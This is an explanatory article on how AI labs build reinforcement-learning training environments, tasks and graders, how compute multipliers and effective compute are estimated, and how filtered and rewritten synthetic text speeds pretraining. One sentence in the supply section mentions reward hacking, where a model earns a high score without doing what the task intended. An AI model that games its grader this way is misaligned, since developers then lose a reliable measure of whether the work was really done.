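# AI-Built Training Environments and Data, and How Far They Stretch Compute

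## What a training environment is and why labs need so many

A training environment is a simulated workspace in which an AI model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. It can be a folder of source code with tools to edit and run it, a copy of a shopping website, or a mock company with email, spreadsheets and chat. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, took up this kind of training in earnest with OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, and some now train on tens of thousands of tasks. AI systems help make those tasks, so a better model can help produce training material for the next one.

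### From text to tasks

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model works through a vast body of text, most of it from the internet, and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token a little more probable. The text supplies the correct answers, so no one has to grade the predictions. Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge and fluent language, but much less practice at completing tasks, because a web page usually shows the finished work without the error messages and repeated attempts that led to it.

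Reinforcement learning (RL) supplies that practice. The model makes its own attempts at a task, and training makes it more likely to repeat the attempts that scored well. In an earlier use of RL on chatbots, the scores reflected which of several answers people preferred. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, date the current wave to o1, which OpenAI trained on math and coding problems with checkable answers. The gains seem to have been large. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one pretrained model, GPT-4o, so its progress over 18 months came from what followed pretraining. It also reports that Google, Anthropic and xAI made significant gains from larger pretraining runs in that period, so RL supplemented pretraining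 on text rather than replacing it.

### One task from start to finish

Suppose a function in a code repository, the folder that holds a program and its history, miscounts the days in leap years, causing one of the program's automatic tests to fail. A developer puts the repository into a container, a sealed-off virtual computer, and prompts the model to fix the function. The model lists the files, opens the one that handles dates and runs the tests to see the error message. It changes a line, but the test still fails, with a different message. It changes another line and the test passes.

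When the model stops, a program runs the tests again. Kourabi and Patel describe the usual rule, under which an attempt succeeds if the tests that used to fail now pass and no test that used to pass now fails. A success scores 1 and a failure scores 0. The training algorithm then changes the weights to make the steps of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely. In this simple scheme the score covers the whole attempt, so the algorithm reinforces the mistaken first edit along with the correct second one, and it takes many attempts for the steps that matter to stand out.

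An *environment* consists of the actions open to the model (in this example, reading, editing and running files) and the state those actions change. A *task* is one goal inside an environment. It consists of a prompt and a *grader*, the program or model that scores an attempt. Many papers call the grader a verifier. A *rollout* is one complete attempt. The *pass rate* is the share of a model's rollouts on a task that the grader accepts, so a model that succeeds in 4 of 16 rollouts has a pass rate of 25%. The pass rate depends on both the task and the model, and it changes as the model learns.

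Practitioners use these terms more loosely. In the older vocabulary of RL, as Barber and Denain point out, the environment includes the scoring rule, and a task is just a starting state. Some practitioners now use "environment" for a single container with one task in it, others for a collection of many. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a technical overview, also includes the scaffold, the software that carries messages between the model and the workspace. These differences matter when companies quote numbers. One copy of a spreadsheet program can hold hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds only one, so "a thousand environments" can mean very different amounts of training material. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the confusion by counting tasks, environments and rollouts separately.

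### Learning by comparing attempts

A score alone does not settle how far to move the weights. Success on a task that the model nearly always solves is no news, and success on one that it nearly always fails is worth a great deal. The algorithm therefore needs a baseline, an estimate of the score to expect. One solution is to train a second model, the critic, to predict it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without the critic. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the method in its DeepSeekMath paper and later used it at larger scale for its R1 reasoning model, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts. The model attempts the same task several times, and the average score of that group serves as the baseline. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the formula for the advantage, the number that determines how strongly the algorithm encourages or discourages an attempt:

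advantage = (score of this attempt − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

If a model attempts a task eight times and succeeds twice, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage rises to about +2.65, giving it a stronger effect on the model's update. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the task even though the developer has used compute on eight rollouts.

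This happens often, and more often as training goes on. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an openly published RL system, reports that the number of problems the model solved on every attempt kept rising during training, so fewer problems in each batch contributed anything. The system therefore sampled extra problems and threw out those with a pass rate of 0% or 100% until the batch was full. With this change, training reached the same performance sooner.

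A measured pass rate of zero is only an estimate, though. A model with a true pass rate of 1% will fail all of 16 attempts about 85% of the time, but all of 128 attempts only about 28% of the time. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects to *DAPO* on this ground, arguing that when every problem gets the same number of attempts, the hard ones drop out and training narrows to problems of medium difficulty. *Reinforce-Ada* instead makes more attempts at the hard problems, which recovers some of the lost signal but uses more compute.

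The people Barber and Denain consulted use rules of thumb. Several wanted a minimum pass rate of 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. A task that no rollout solves may be impossible, and one founder would accept such a task only if a second person had solved it without seeing the answer. Developers might also retire a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. The algorithm could still learn from it, since some attempts fail, but the developers judge that harder tasks are a better use of the compute.

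Such filters can remove most of a task collection. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, started with 10,000 tool-use tasks. It first removed those that neither a strong model nor its own starting model ever passed, then those that the starting model already solved reliably or never solved. About 2,000 remained. Many of the removed tasks were sound but too easy or too hard for that model, and filtering for a weaker or stronger model would have left a different selection.

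### Why supply runs short

Pretraining could draw on text that people had already put on the internet for other reasons. Kourabi and Patel observe that RL has no equivalent stock and that developers must build most tasks from scratch. Each task needs a working starting state, a clear goal, and a grader that judges correctly even when the model does something no one foresaw. Existing benchmarks, the test sets researchers use to compare models, are far too small to train on. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* notes that those for agents typically hold a few dozen to a few hundred tasks. By comparison, DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from the code-hosting site GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

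Tasks also become less useful as a model improves. A task that the model solves 5% of the time may be ideal this month, but once training has raised that rate past 70%, the developer wants something harder. Choosing better among existing tasks only delays the problem, because *SENTINEL* (2026) points out that such methods add nothing once the pool has run out of informative tasks. Workspaces stay useful for longer. Kourabi and Patel report that labs buy a copy of a website once and reuse it for later models, and that they keep old rollouts as training examples. Developers therefore mostly need a continuing supply of new tasks and graders, plus new workspaces when they move into a new kind of work.

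The best indication of current scale comes from a seller, Brendan Foody, whose company Mercor organises human experts to produce training data. In a 2026 talk, which the investment firm Sequoia Capital published as *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, he said that certain leading laboratories "might buy 50,000 tasks a month" from Mercor. He has an interest in giving a large number, and his wording is imprecise. Barber and Denain heard from both laboratory staff and vendors that the hard part is expanding production without losing quality. Experts are not especially difficult to find, but it is harder to manage them, check their work and make sure they aren't secretly using a chatbot to do it. Graders also need many rounds of revision to guard against reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the task intended. One researcher complained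 of many useless environments, often buggy copies of websites that someone had generated with AI and barely checked.

Chinese buyers seem to have reached the same view. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the country's data companies, reports that demand there has moved from labelled data to tasks, environments and graders. Model developers have begun to run ablations, training with and without a supplier's data to see whether it helps, and to blacklist suppliers whose data is a mess.

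### Who makes them, and for what kinds of work

Model developers build some environments themselves, which avoids paying a vendor's margin and keeps their training priorities secret, and they buy many others. By January 2026 Kourabi and Patel had counted more than 35 startups selling environments, most with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Older data vendors such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, have moved into environments, and their strength is staffing large projects quickly. Companies that own widely used software have an advantage in simulating it. Barber and Denain think some of them, such as the payments firm Stripe or Benchling, which makes software for biologists, probably help with environments when they partner with a laboratory. These groups have since begun to overlap. Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor raises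 $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation* that Mercor bought the startup Deeptune in July 2026, acquiring hundreds of recreated business applications. Mercor has sold mostly to the leading laboratories, and it now wants to sell to ordinary companies that train their own agents.

Mathematics and code came first because they were the easiest to check. A mathematics problem needs only a known answer to compare against, with no workspace, and software often comes with tests. Coding is still in heavy demand, but one of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that mathematics "might be shrinking", and another found that mathematical skill carries over less well to other work. Growth has shifted to office work. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the startup Plato pays professionals to rebuild their own jobs as simulations, in fields that include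 customer support, accounting and healthcare administration. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) describes how Bespoke Labs simulates whole firms, with their code, support tickets, email and chat threads. A single training programme, such as the one in *Thomson* (2026), can now range from reasoning questions that take one response to research reports that the model must assemble from supplied documents.

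Office work is harder to grade than code. In a legal environment Foody described in the Sequoia Capital talk, lawyers from large firms write a scenario based on a real project and outline the messages, emails and files that would surround it. They use AI models to help fill in those documents, which then go into copies of Google's office programs. The model being trained must compare the maximum liability of two oil companies under a particular statute. No unit test can grade the answer, so the lawyers write a rubric, a list of the points that a correct response must contain. The tasks are also getting longer. Foody said that developers mostly do not yet train agents on work of more than ten hours, but he expects them to move to tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours.

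AI already does some of this building. Foody (2026) writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor spends three times as much on inference (running AI models) as on employee salaries. That comparison appears to leave out the outside experts, who worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Foody thinks people remain essential for writing tasks and rubrics in most fields, because a model cannot reliably spot mistakes beyond its own ability. He makes exceptions for some code and security work, and for weak models that learn from stronger ones. His company sells expert labour, so he is not a neutral source, but his view raises the first of two questions, which is how much of the work of building tasks, environments and training text AI can do. The second is how valuable the results are, measured by the extra computing power a developer would need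 to get the same model without them.

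## What effective compute means, and when better data counts as more of it

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, and last year's methods would need 4 × 10^25 to match it. Relative to those methods, the run has an effective compute of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the new methods have a *compute multiplier* of 4. Better data can have a compute multiplier too, which is why Anson Ho prefers the term "software progress" to the usual "algorithmic progress" in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a review for Epoch AI.

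In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, explained the idea in terms of money. In his example, quoted in Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a 2× multiplier lets a developer score 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million. The example uses the same multiplier for small and large runs, but the multiplier often differs between them.

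Some writers use "effective compute" more broadly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also includes cheaper hardware and bigger budgets as multipliers, and puts total growth at about 10× a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the term for the amount of research that AI systems can do on a fixed stock of chips, which depends on the compute needed to run models rather than train them. Claims that better data is equivalent to some multiple of compute normally refer only to training.

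### Reading a multiplier off two curves

To measure a multiplier, a developer trains models of several sizes with the old method and with the new one, and plots each series' capability against the logarithm of its training compute. The multiplier at a chosen level of capability is the compute the old method needs to reach it divided by the compute the new method needs. Meta did this with a series of small models before it released Muse Spark, and *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the new pretraining recipe matched the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's previous model, with less than a tenth of the compute. The recipe changed the architecture, the optimisation and the choice of data together, so the figure does not show how much the data contributed.

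If both curves are straight, parallel lines, the multiplier has a simple formula. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one capability scale, and then related capability to compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k is the benefit of more compute, and b rises as algorithms and data improve. Setting the old and new capabilities equal gives

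multiplier = e^((new b − old b) ÷ k)

The estimate of k comes from comparing models within each of three of Meta's LLaMA families, because models in a family share a training recipe but differ in compute. The average value of k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the yearly multiplier was e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This result is very sensitive to k because k is in the denominator of the exponent. Using the LLaMA 2 models alone gives about 4× a year, and using the LLaMA 3.1 models alone gives about 20×.

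### From multipliers to years

A multiplier is easier to judge as an amount of time. If software improves by a constant factor each year, the gains compound, and a one-off gain is worth

years = ln(multiplier) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

If progress runs at 3× a year, a 4× gain is worth about 1.3 years of progress (ln 4 ÷ ln 3). At 10× a year, it is worth about 0.6 years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) contains an early use of this conversion. It puts the gain from the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, at 7.2×, or nearly two years of progress at the average pace of the preceding nine years.

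Ryan Greenblatt gives a lower figure in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He considers how much AI companies could gain by no longer botching their largest training runs, and remarks that even a 4× multiplier is "only around half of a year of progress". That implies growth of 16× a year, which is high for software alone but reasonable for software and compute together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of training compute for the most compute-intensive models at about 5× a year, and gains in algorithmic efficiency at 2–6×. If efficiency grows 3× a year, combined growth is 15× a year, and a 4× gain is worth 0.51 years. A 4× gain from better data can therefore be worth over a year of software progress but only about six months of overall progress.

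### How fast software improves

The conversion is only as accurate as the yearly rate it uses, and published rates vary widely. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives one of the lowest. It holds the data and the model's size fixed, which excludes most of what better data could add. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives one of the highest. It estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability falls after a model first reaches it. The ranges below come from Ho's review, except for the range from Ho and colleagues, which comes from their own paper.

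| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range | Value of a 4× gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Algorithms, with data and model size fixed | 1.6× | not given | 2.9 years |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 1.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 1× to 50× | 0.8 years |
| Ho's own guess | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× | 0.6 years |
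| MIRI | Catching up to a known capability level | 20× (60× with other weights) | 2× to 200× | 0.5 years |

The ranges are wide because there is little good data. Outsiders often don't know how much compute went into a model, and benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend. One common method, which MIRI uses, is to pick a level of capability, find each model that reached it with less compute than any before, and draw a line through them. With few models, this can give absurd results. Ho points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute, which extrapolates to an efficiency gain of 5^12, or more than 200 million times, per year. Statistical models avoid this problem but need stronger assumptions. In one of his own, Ho assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given date, and the economist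 Parker Whitfill has argued that this could have exaggerated the growth rate as much as ninefold.

The largest gap in these estimates is post-training, the stage that includes RL. Developers publish so little about the compute they use there that none of the estimates fully captures the gains, and better training environments have their effect mainly in that stage. Ho tries to account for these gains in the guess of 10×, but does so by judgement.

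Similar numbers can also measure different quantities. Byrnes compares a 3× estimate for pretraining, Amodei's guess of 4×, and a figure of about 3× from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which measures the cost of running models, not training them. He suspects that Amodei's figure double-counts some gains. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, so the share of its computing power in use drops from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then bring the share back to 60%. If the company counts that repair as a 1.5× software gain and also counts all the new chips as added compute, it counts the same improvement twice.

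Byrnes uses nanochat, a small open model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, as a sanity check. It matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train, against roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes attributes a factor of 6 in that 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware. The remaining factor of 100 comes to about 1.9× a year, well below Ho's 10×. Ho also has doubts about the 10× figure, because it would mean a million-fold gain in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose designs are fairly similar. Part of such a gain may come from better data, and part from improvements that matter more in large models than in small ones like nanochat.

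### When the multiplier depends on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by comparing the Transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the design it replaced. They trained small models of both kinds, with at most 29 million weights, on the same collection of web text. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match the loss (the average error in predicting the next token) of a Transformer trained with about 10^15 FLOP, and 29 times as much to match that of one trained with about 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Ho's review cites an earlier version of the paper, which gave 6.3× and 26×.

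The gap widens because the two curves have different slopes. In both designs, the part of the loss that training can remove falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. The multiplier therefore grows as the LSTM's compute raised to the power of 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the multiplier.

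Gundlach and colleagues then extend the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, and estimate a total gain of 3,360× over the LSTM. The switch to an early Transformer recipe contributes 352×, a better balance between model size and data 3.7×, and everything else 2.6×. The earlier version gave more than 20,000× at 10^23 FLOP. Both figures depend on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, with the LSTM's measured loss at 10^16 FLOP unchanged, the 3,360× could be anything from 485× to 35,860×. The experiments are good evidence that the multiplier grows with scale, at least for this pair of designs, but weak evidence for its size in a leading model.

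Scale-dependence also means that the rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers with mixture-of-experts layers, which use only part of the network for each token, trained with more compute every year. The multiplier grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2× against ordinary Transformers. A developer deciding whether to buy better data today needs a comparison with its current recipe, since LSTMs are no longer a realistic alternative.

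The multiplier for data could rise or fall with scale. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on it, noting that loss is hard to compare between datasets because it depends on the text used for measurement. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Tillman, 2026) cites a study in which filtering out poor text helped small training runs, but with enough compute it was best not to filter. Tillman expects RL on checkable tasks to become more valuable with scale, partly because small models solve too few tasks to learn from. But no one has published a clean curve of how its value changes with scale, so a multiplier measured in small RL runs may not hold in large ones.

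### Compute that distillation leaves out

Distillation means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one, its teacher. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT and took 3% as much compute to train. Ignoring the small loss of capability, the multiplier is about 33. But DistilBERT needed BERT as its teacher, and training both took 103% of the original compute, so there was no saving. If ten such models had learned from the same teacher, each one's share would be a tenth of BERT's compute plus its own 3%, or 13% in total, and the multiplier would be 100 ÷ 13, or about 8.

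A company that already has the teacher can reasonably ignore what it spent on that model when deciding how to train the next small one. But ignoring that spending gives a misleading measure of progress at the frontier. Ho points out that distillation lets a developer reach a known capability more cheaply but doesn't raise the best capability it can reach with its largest training run. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate because of the extra compute behind them. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the fall in running costs in *The Price of Progress*, because small models keep learning from better and better teachers.

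Synthetic data and AI-built tasks raise the same problem even when the model that makes them is no larger than the one that learns from them. Writing tasks, attempting them to see whether they are solvable, and discarding the bad ones all take compute, so a developer that counts only the final training run will overstate the multiplier.

### One multiplier for each skill

A multiplier also depends on the test. Anson Ho and Arden Berg, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, estimated that GPT-4o would have needed on the order of 10× more pretraining compute to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on GPQA, MATH and Mock AIME, which test science and mathematics. The multiplier could be different for drafting a contract or running a customer-support desk. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI finds a clear acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, but warns that the evidence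 is concentrated in programming and mathematics, and that progress on work that is harder to check may not have accelerated as much.

An advantage on one set of tests can even become a disadvantage on another. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page records that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a record mathematics score of 170 on Epoch's capability index, but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. If the difference came from training data, Astra's data would have a multiplier above 1 in mathematics and below 1 in software engineering, relative to Fable's. An average can hide this, and a seller of training data can choose the test on which its product looks best.

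Sometimes there is no multiplier. Suppose that models trained on the old data level off at 30% on a set of office tasks, however much compute they get, and that a model trained in new environments scores 50%. No amount of compute on the old data would match the new model. Gundlach and colleagues' formal definition leaves the multiplier undefined where a method has reached its ceiling. A ceiling is hard to distinguish from a very slow climb over the range of compute that a developer can afford to test, so a multiplier in the thousands may come from extending the old curve past the point where performance stopped rising.

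Tadepalli separates capability, the share of tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the output per unit of compute on tasks it can already do. If the two were interchangeable, enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible. Byrnes likewise describes reasoning and the ability to handle images and sound as changes that are "not really quantifiable as" efficiency. Ho and Berg did quantify reasoning, assuming that more pretraining would eventually have raised GPT-4o's scores to o1's. That assumption is plausible for benchmarks where GPT-4o was already improving with scale, but much less so for a skill that barely appears in the old data. For such a skill, a developer learns more from the new score than from a multiplier.

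### One-off gains, yearly rates and rising rates

Even a well-measured multiplier does not show whether progress is speeding up. Suppose software improvements multiply effective compute by 3 each year, and a developer finds a dataset that multiplies it by a further 4. The developer moves about 1.3 years ahead of the trend and, if growth continues at 3× a year, stays 1.3 years ahead. Now suppose the developer instead finds a way of making data that raises growth from 3× to 4× a year. After one year, the developer has only 1.33× as much effective compute as the trend, but after about 4.8 years this gain overtakes the one-off 4×, and it keeps growing.

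A yearly rate of progress is usually the sum of many one-off gains. Greenblatt expects better training environments to drive a substantial part of AI progress, but argues that the existing trend already includes such gains, because earlier improvements in environments helped produce it. Without new gains of this kind, progress would slow. The argument is weaker if companies got little value from good environments before 2025. Greenblatt concedes this is possible, but sees little public evidence for it.

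Multiplying one-off gains together can also overstate their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues measured improvements to language models separately and got multipliers whose product was 21.7×, but the same improvements combined in one model gave only 7.9×. Two datasets that each save half the compute may therefore save much less than three quarters together, especially if a model learns the same things from both.

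The rate would keep rising if each improvement made the next one easier to produce, for example if better models built better environments, which then trained better models. Greenblatt thinks this could happen, but in 2025 he expected it to build up gradually and saw little sign of it in the overall pace. Tadepalli's test for a self-sustaining acceleration is whether the growth rate keeps rising as AI improves, with the number of chips and human researchers held constant. Neither a single 4× gain from AI-built data nor a lasting increase in the rate from 3× to 4× a year would meet that test.

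## How much better text data has saved in pretraining

In August 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Forecasters usually estimate how much compute has contributed and credit the rest to algorithms, so they count gains from better data as algorithmic. Steven Byrnes discusses the argument in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. If better text has saved a lot of compute, AI systems that produce better text could save more.

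Millidge's main evidence is a comparison of two open models. Qwen3, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, has almost the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. He attributes this to a larger training dataset that is much closer to the tasks people test, including a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. He adds that Llama 2 probably still retains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody measures that. He also points to how much AI companies pay for data, estimating the yearly revenue of two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, at about $1 billion each.

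This evidence is weak, and Millidge admits that he is arguing mostly from experience. Qwen3 was trained on a larger dataset than Llama 2, which takes more compute, so comparing the two is not fair. Spending on data shows what companies expect to gain from it, which may differ from what they do gain. As a better test, Millidge suggests training with an old and a new recipe on both old and new data, using the same compute each time. He says he would bet that the data makes the larger difference.

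### Seven recipes and seven corpora

An experiment from September 2026 came close to that test. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose one published training recipe (an architecture, an optimiser and their settings) and one public corpus, or collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The corpora ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger selection from the whole web. The experimenters trained models on combinations of these recipes and corpora at compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and looked for the best balance between model size and the amount of text at each budget.

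Loss is a poor way to compare models trained on different text, so the study used scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At 10^19 FLOP, the change from 2019 to 2025 data had a compute multiplier of 12.0×, or 1.51× a year. The change in training recipes over the same period had a multiplier of 3.7×, or 1.24× a year.

In a full grid of recipes and corpora at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, a simple model that adds one effect for the recipe and one for the corpus explained 88% of the variance in scores, so a better corpus helped old and new recipes about equally. The other 12% includes both interactions and noise, which can't be separated because each combination was run only once. Updating the recipe and the corpus together gained 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, which is less than the 44× obtained by multiplying the separate gains of 12.0× and 3.7×. New recipes may help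 less at the very small budgets where a model with good data already matches the 2019 baseline.

The experimenters warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. Their largest compute budget is a millionth of a 10^25 FLOP training run. Many improvements to recipes help mainly in large runs, where they keep training stable and let a developer use thousands of chips at once. Better data may help less in large runs, because a large model has enough spare capacity to tolerate junk, and strict filtering leaves so little text that a large run has to repeat it dozens of times. The ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 could therefore shrink or even reverse in a leading model.

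The choice of benchmarks matters too. The Pile, a corpus that includes medical papers, patents and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText. The experimenters suspect that training on such documents helps little with multiple-choice questions about ordinary English prose, and a legal or medical test might have ranked the two differently. They also did only limited tuning of the learning rate, so the true uncertainty is larger than their error bars.

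Most of the corpora are different selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The experiment did not test synthetic data, so the 12.0× mainly measures better scraping, cleaning and filtering. The gains from better selection are limited, because at some point the corpus already contains the best pages. Researchers can improve selection by trial and error, which is why Ryan Greenblatt thinks automated researchers could speed it up.

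### Copying a model's judgement

AI models already do part of the filtering. Hugging Face, an AI company, used the usual method to make an educational version of FineWeb, its public corpus. A large model, Llama 3 70B, rated a sample of web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Hugging Face then trained a small classifier to predict those ratings, ran it over the whole corpus and kept the pages with high scores.

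The small classifier approximates the language model's judgement using a tiny fraction of the compute. A language model performs roughly two operations per weight to read a token, so a model with 70 billion weights would need about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP to read 10 trillion tokens, which is 14% of a 10^25 FLOP training run.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, measured how much choosing pages by such ratings improves a model. They trained models with 1.2 billion weights on 21 billion tokens from different sources and averaged each model's scores on 12 benchmarks. Models trained on FineWeb pages rated 4 or 5 scored 11.82 out of 100, and models trained on pages rated 0 or 1 scored 8.83. The scores are low because the models are small, but the gap is far larger than the variation between repeated runs, which was at most about half a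 point.

### Rewriting pages

A language model, the rewriter, can also improve a page by rewriting it. The developer gives it the page with a prompt such as "turn this into a clear encyclopedia article" or "turn this into questions and answers". The developer may discard the worst results, then mixes the rest with ordinary web text. The rewriter can be fairly small because the facts are supposed to come from the page.

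*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of the effect on loss. It covers more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights, trained on up to 200 billion tokens. Mistral 7B rewrote the text, and the baseline was unfiltered Common Crawl. Models trained on one third rewritten and two thirds natural text reached the same loss as the baseline 5 to 10 times faster at the larger data budgets. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on natural text.

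A leading developer would probably save less than 5–10×, because the study's baseline was unfiltered text. Rewriting a messy page also cleans it, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge when they compare the method to aggressive filtering. A developer that already filters its text has some of that benefit, and the study does not show how much of the saving would remain.

Niklaus and colleagues used stronger baselines. The table shows some of their results, all for models of the same size trained on 21 billion tokens. In the mixtures, half of the tokens come from natural pages rated 4 or 5, and the other half come from text rewritten by Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model.

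| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Pages rated 0 or 1 | 8.83 |
| Pages rated 4 or 5 | 11.82 |
| Mixture with low-rated pages rewritten as tutorials | 12.99 |
| DCLM, the best existing corpus in the comparison | 13.77 |
| Mixture with high-rated pages rewritten as tutorials | 14.30 |
| Mixture with high-rated pages rewritten as tables | 14.83 |
| Mixture with high-rated pages rewritten as mathematics problems | 15.31 |

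The third row is the most surprising, because replacing half of the good pages with rewritten bad ones raised the score. Rewriting can therefore recover useful text from pages that a filter would throw away. However, these scores were all measured at a single budget, so they do not give a compute multiplier.

Part of the gain also comes from the format. With a better rewriter, text formatted as tables raised scores by 18.72 points on SQuAD v2, a reading test in which a model answers questions about a passage. The same text lowered scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, from 9.25 to 7.66. Niklaus and colleagues distinguish the general quality of text from its resemblance to the benchmarks. Because of this effect, which Millidge described, a large gain on an average of question-and-answer tests may overstate the gain in other work.

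The choice of measure may also explain why two studies disagree about the best mixture. Kang and colleagues found that about 30% rewritten text worked best, while Niklaus and colleagues got their highest scores with 60–80%. Kang's group measured how well models predict natural text, which favours training on natural text, while Niklaus's group measured how well models answer questions. The groups also used different prompts and baselines, so this is only a likely explanation. They agree that a mixture beats rewritten text alone.

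They also agree that a bigger rewriter is not necessarily better. In Kang and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B produced more useful text than the 3B version, but the 70B version was no better than the 8B, and worse at encyclopedia-style rewriting. In Niklaus and colleagues' tests, Gemma 3 1B scored 15.31 and the 27B version 14.76. Variety may be one reason. When Niklaus and colleagues asked two small models to write mathematics problems, Qwen3 followed the instructions every time, while SmolLM2 gave a complete solution only 68% of the time. But 7,619 of 10,000 texts from Qwen3 began with the same word, and SmolLM2's messier text trained better models.

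The largest published multiplier is a 7.7× speed-up, reported in *BeyondWeb* (2025) by DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation. The company trained models with 8 billion weights on a mixture of 40% text rewritten with its own method and 60% RedPajama, a lightly cleaned web corpus. After 23.2 billion tokens, these models matched the accuracy of a model trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama alone. The speed-up was 2.7× compared with a mixture containing Nemotron-Synth, a strong public set of rewritten text from Nvidia.

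The second comparison is a better measure of what DatologyAI's method offers a developer that already rewrites its data. In the first, the company rewrote pages from a carefully selected corpus, while the baseline used RedPajama as it was, so the 7.7× includes the benefit of better source pages. A smaller test in *BeyondWeb* separates the effect of rewriting from that of source quality. Models with 1 billion weights scored 45.6% after training on an equal mixture of good and poor web pages. The score rose to 48.6% when DatologyAI rewrote the poor pages, and to 49.2% when it replaced them with rewritten good pages. Most of the gain to 49.2% came from rewriting, even though the good pages were already in the mixture.

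### Writing textbooks and problems

A model can also write new text instead of rewriting a page. Kang and colleagues took keywords from web pages and asked Mistral 7B for textbook chapters on those subjects, with definitions, examples and exercises, for different kinds of reader. The facts then come mostly from what the model learned in training. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) describes SynthLLM, a method between these two that uses pretraining documents to generate synthetic data for mathematical reasoning.

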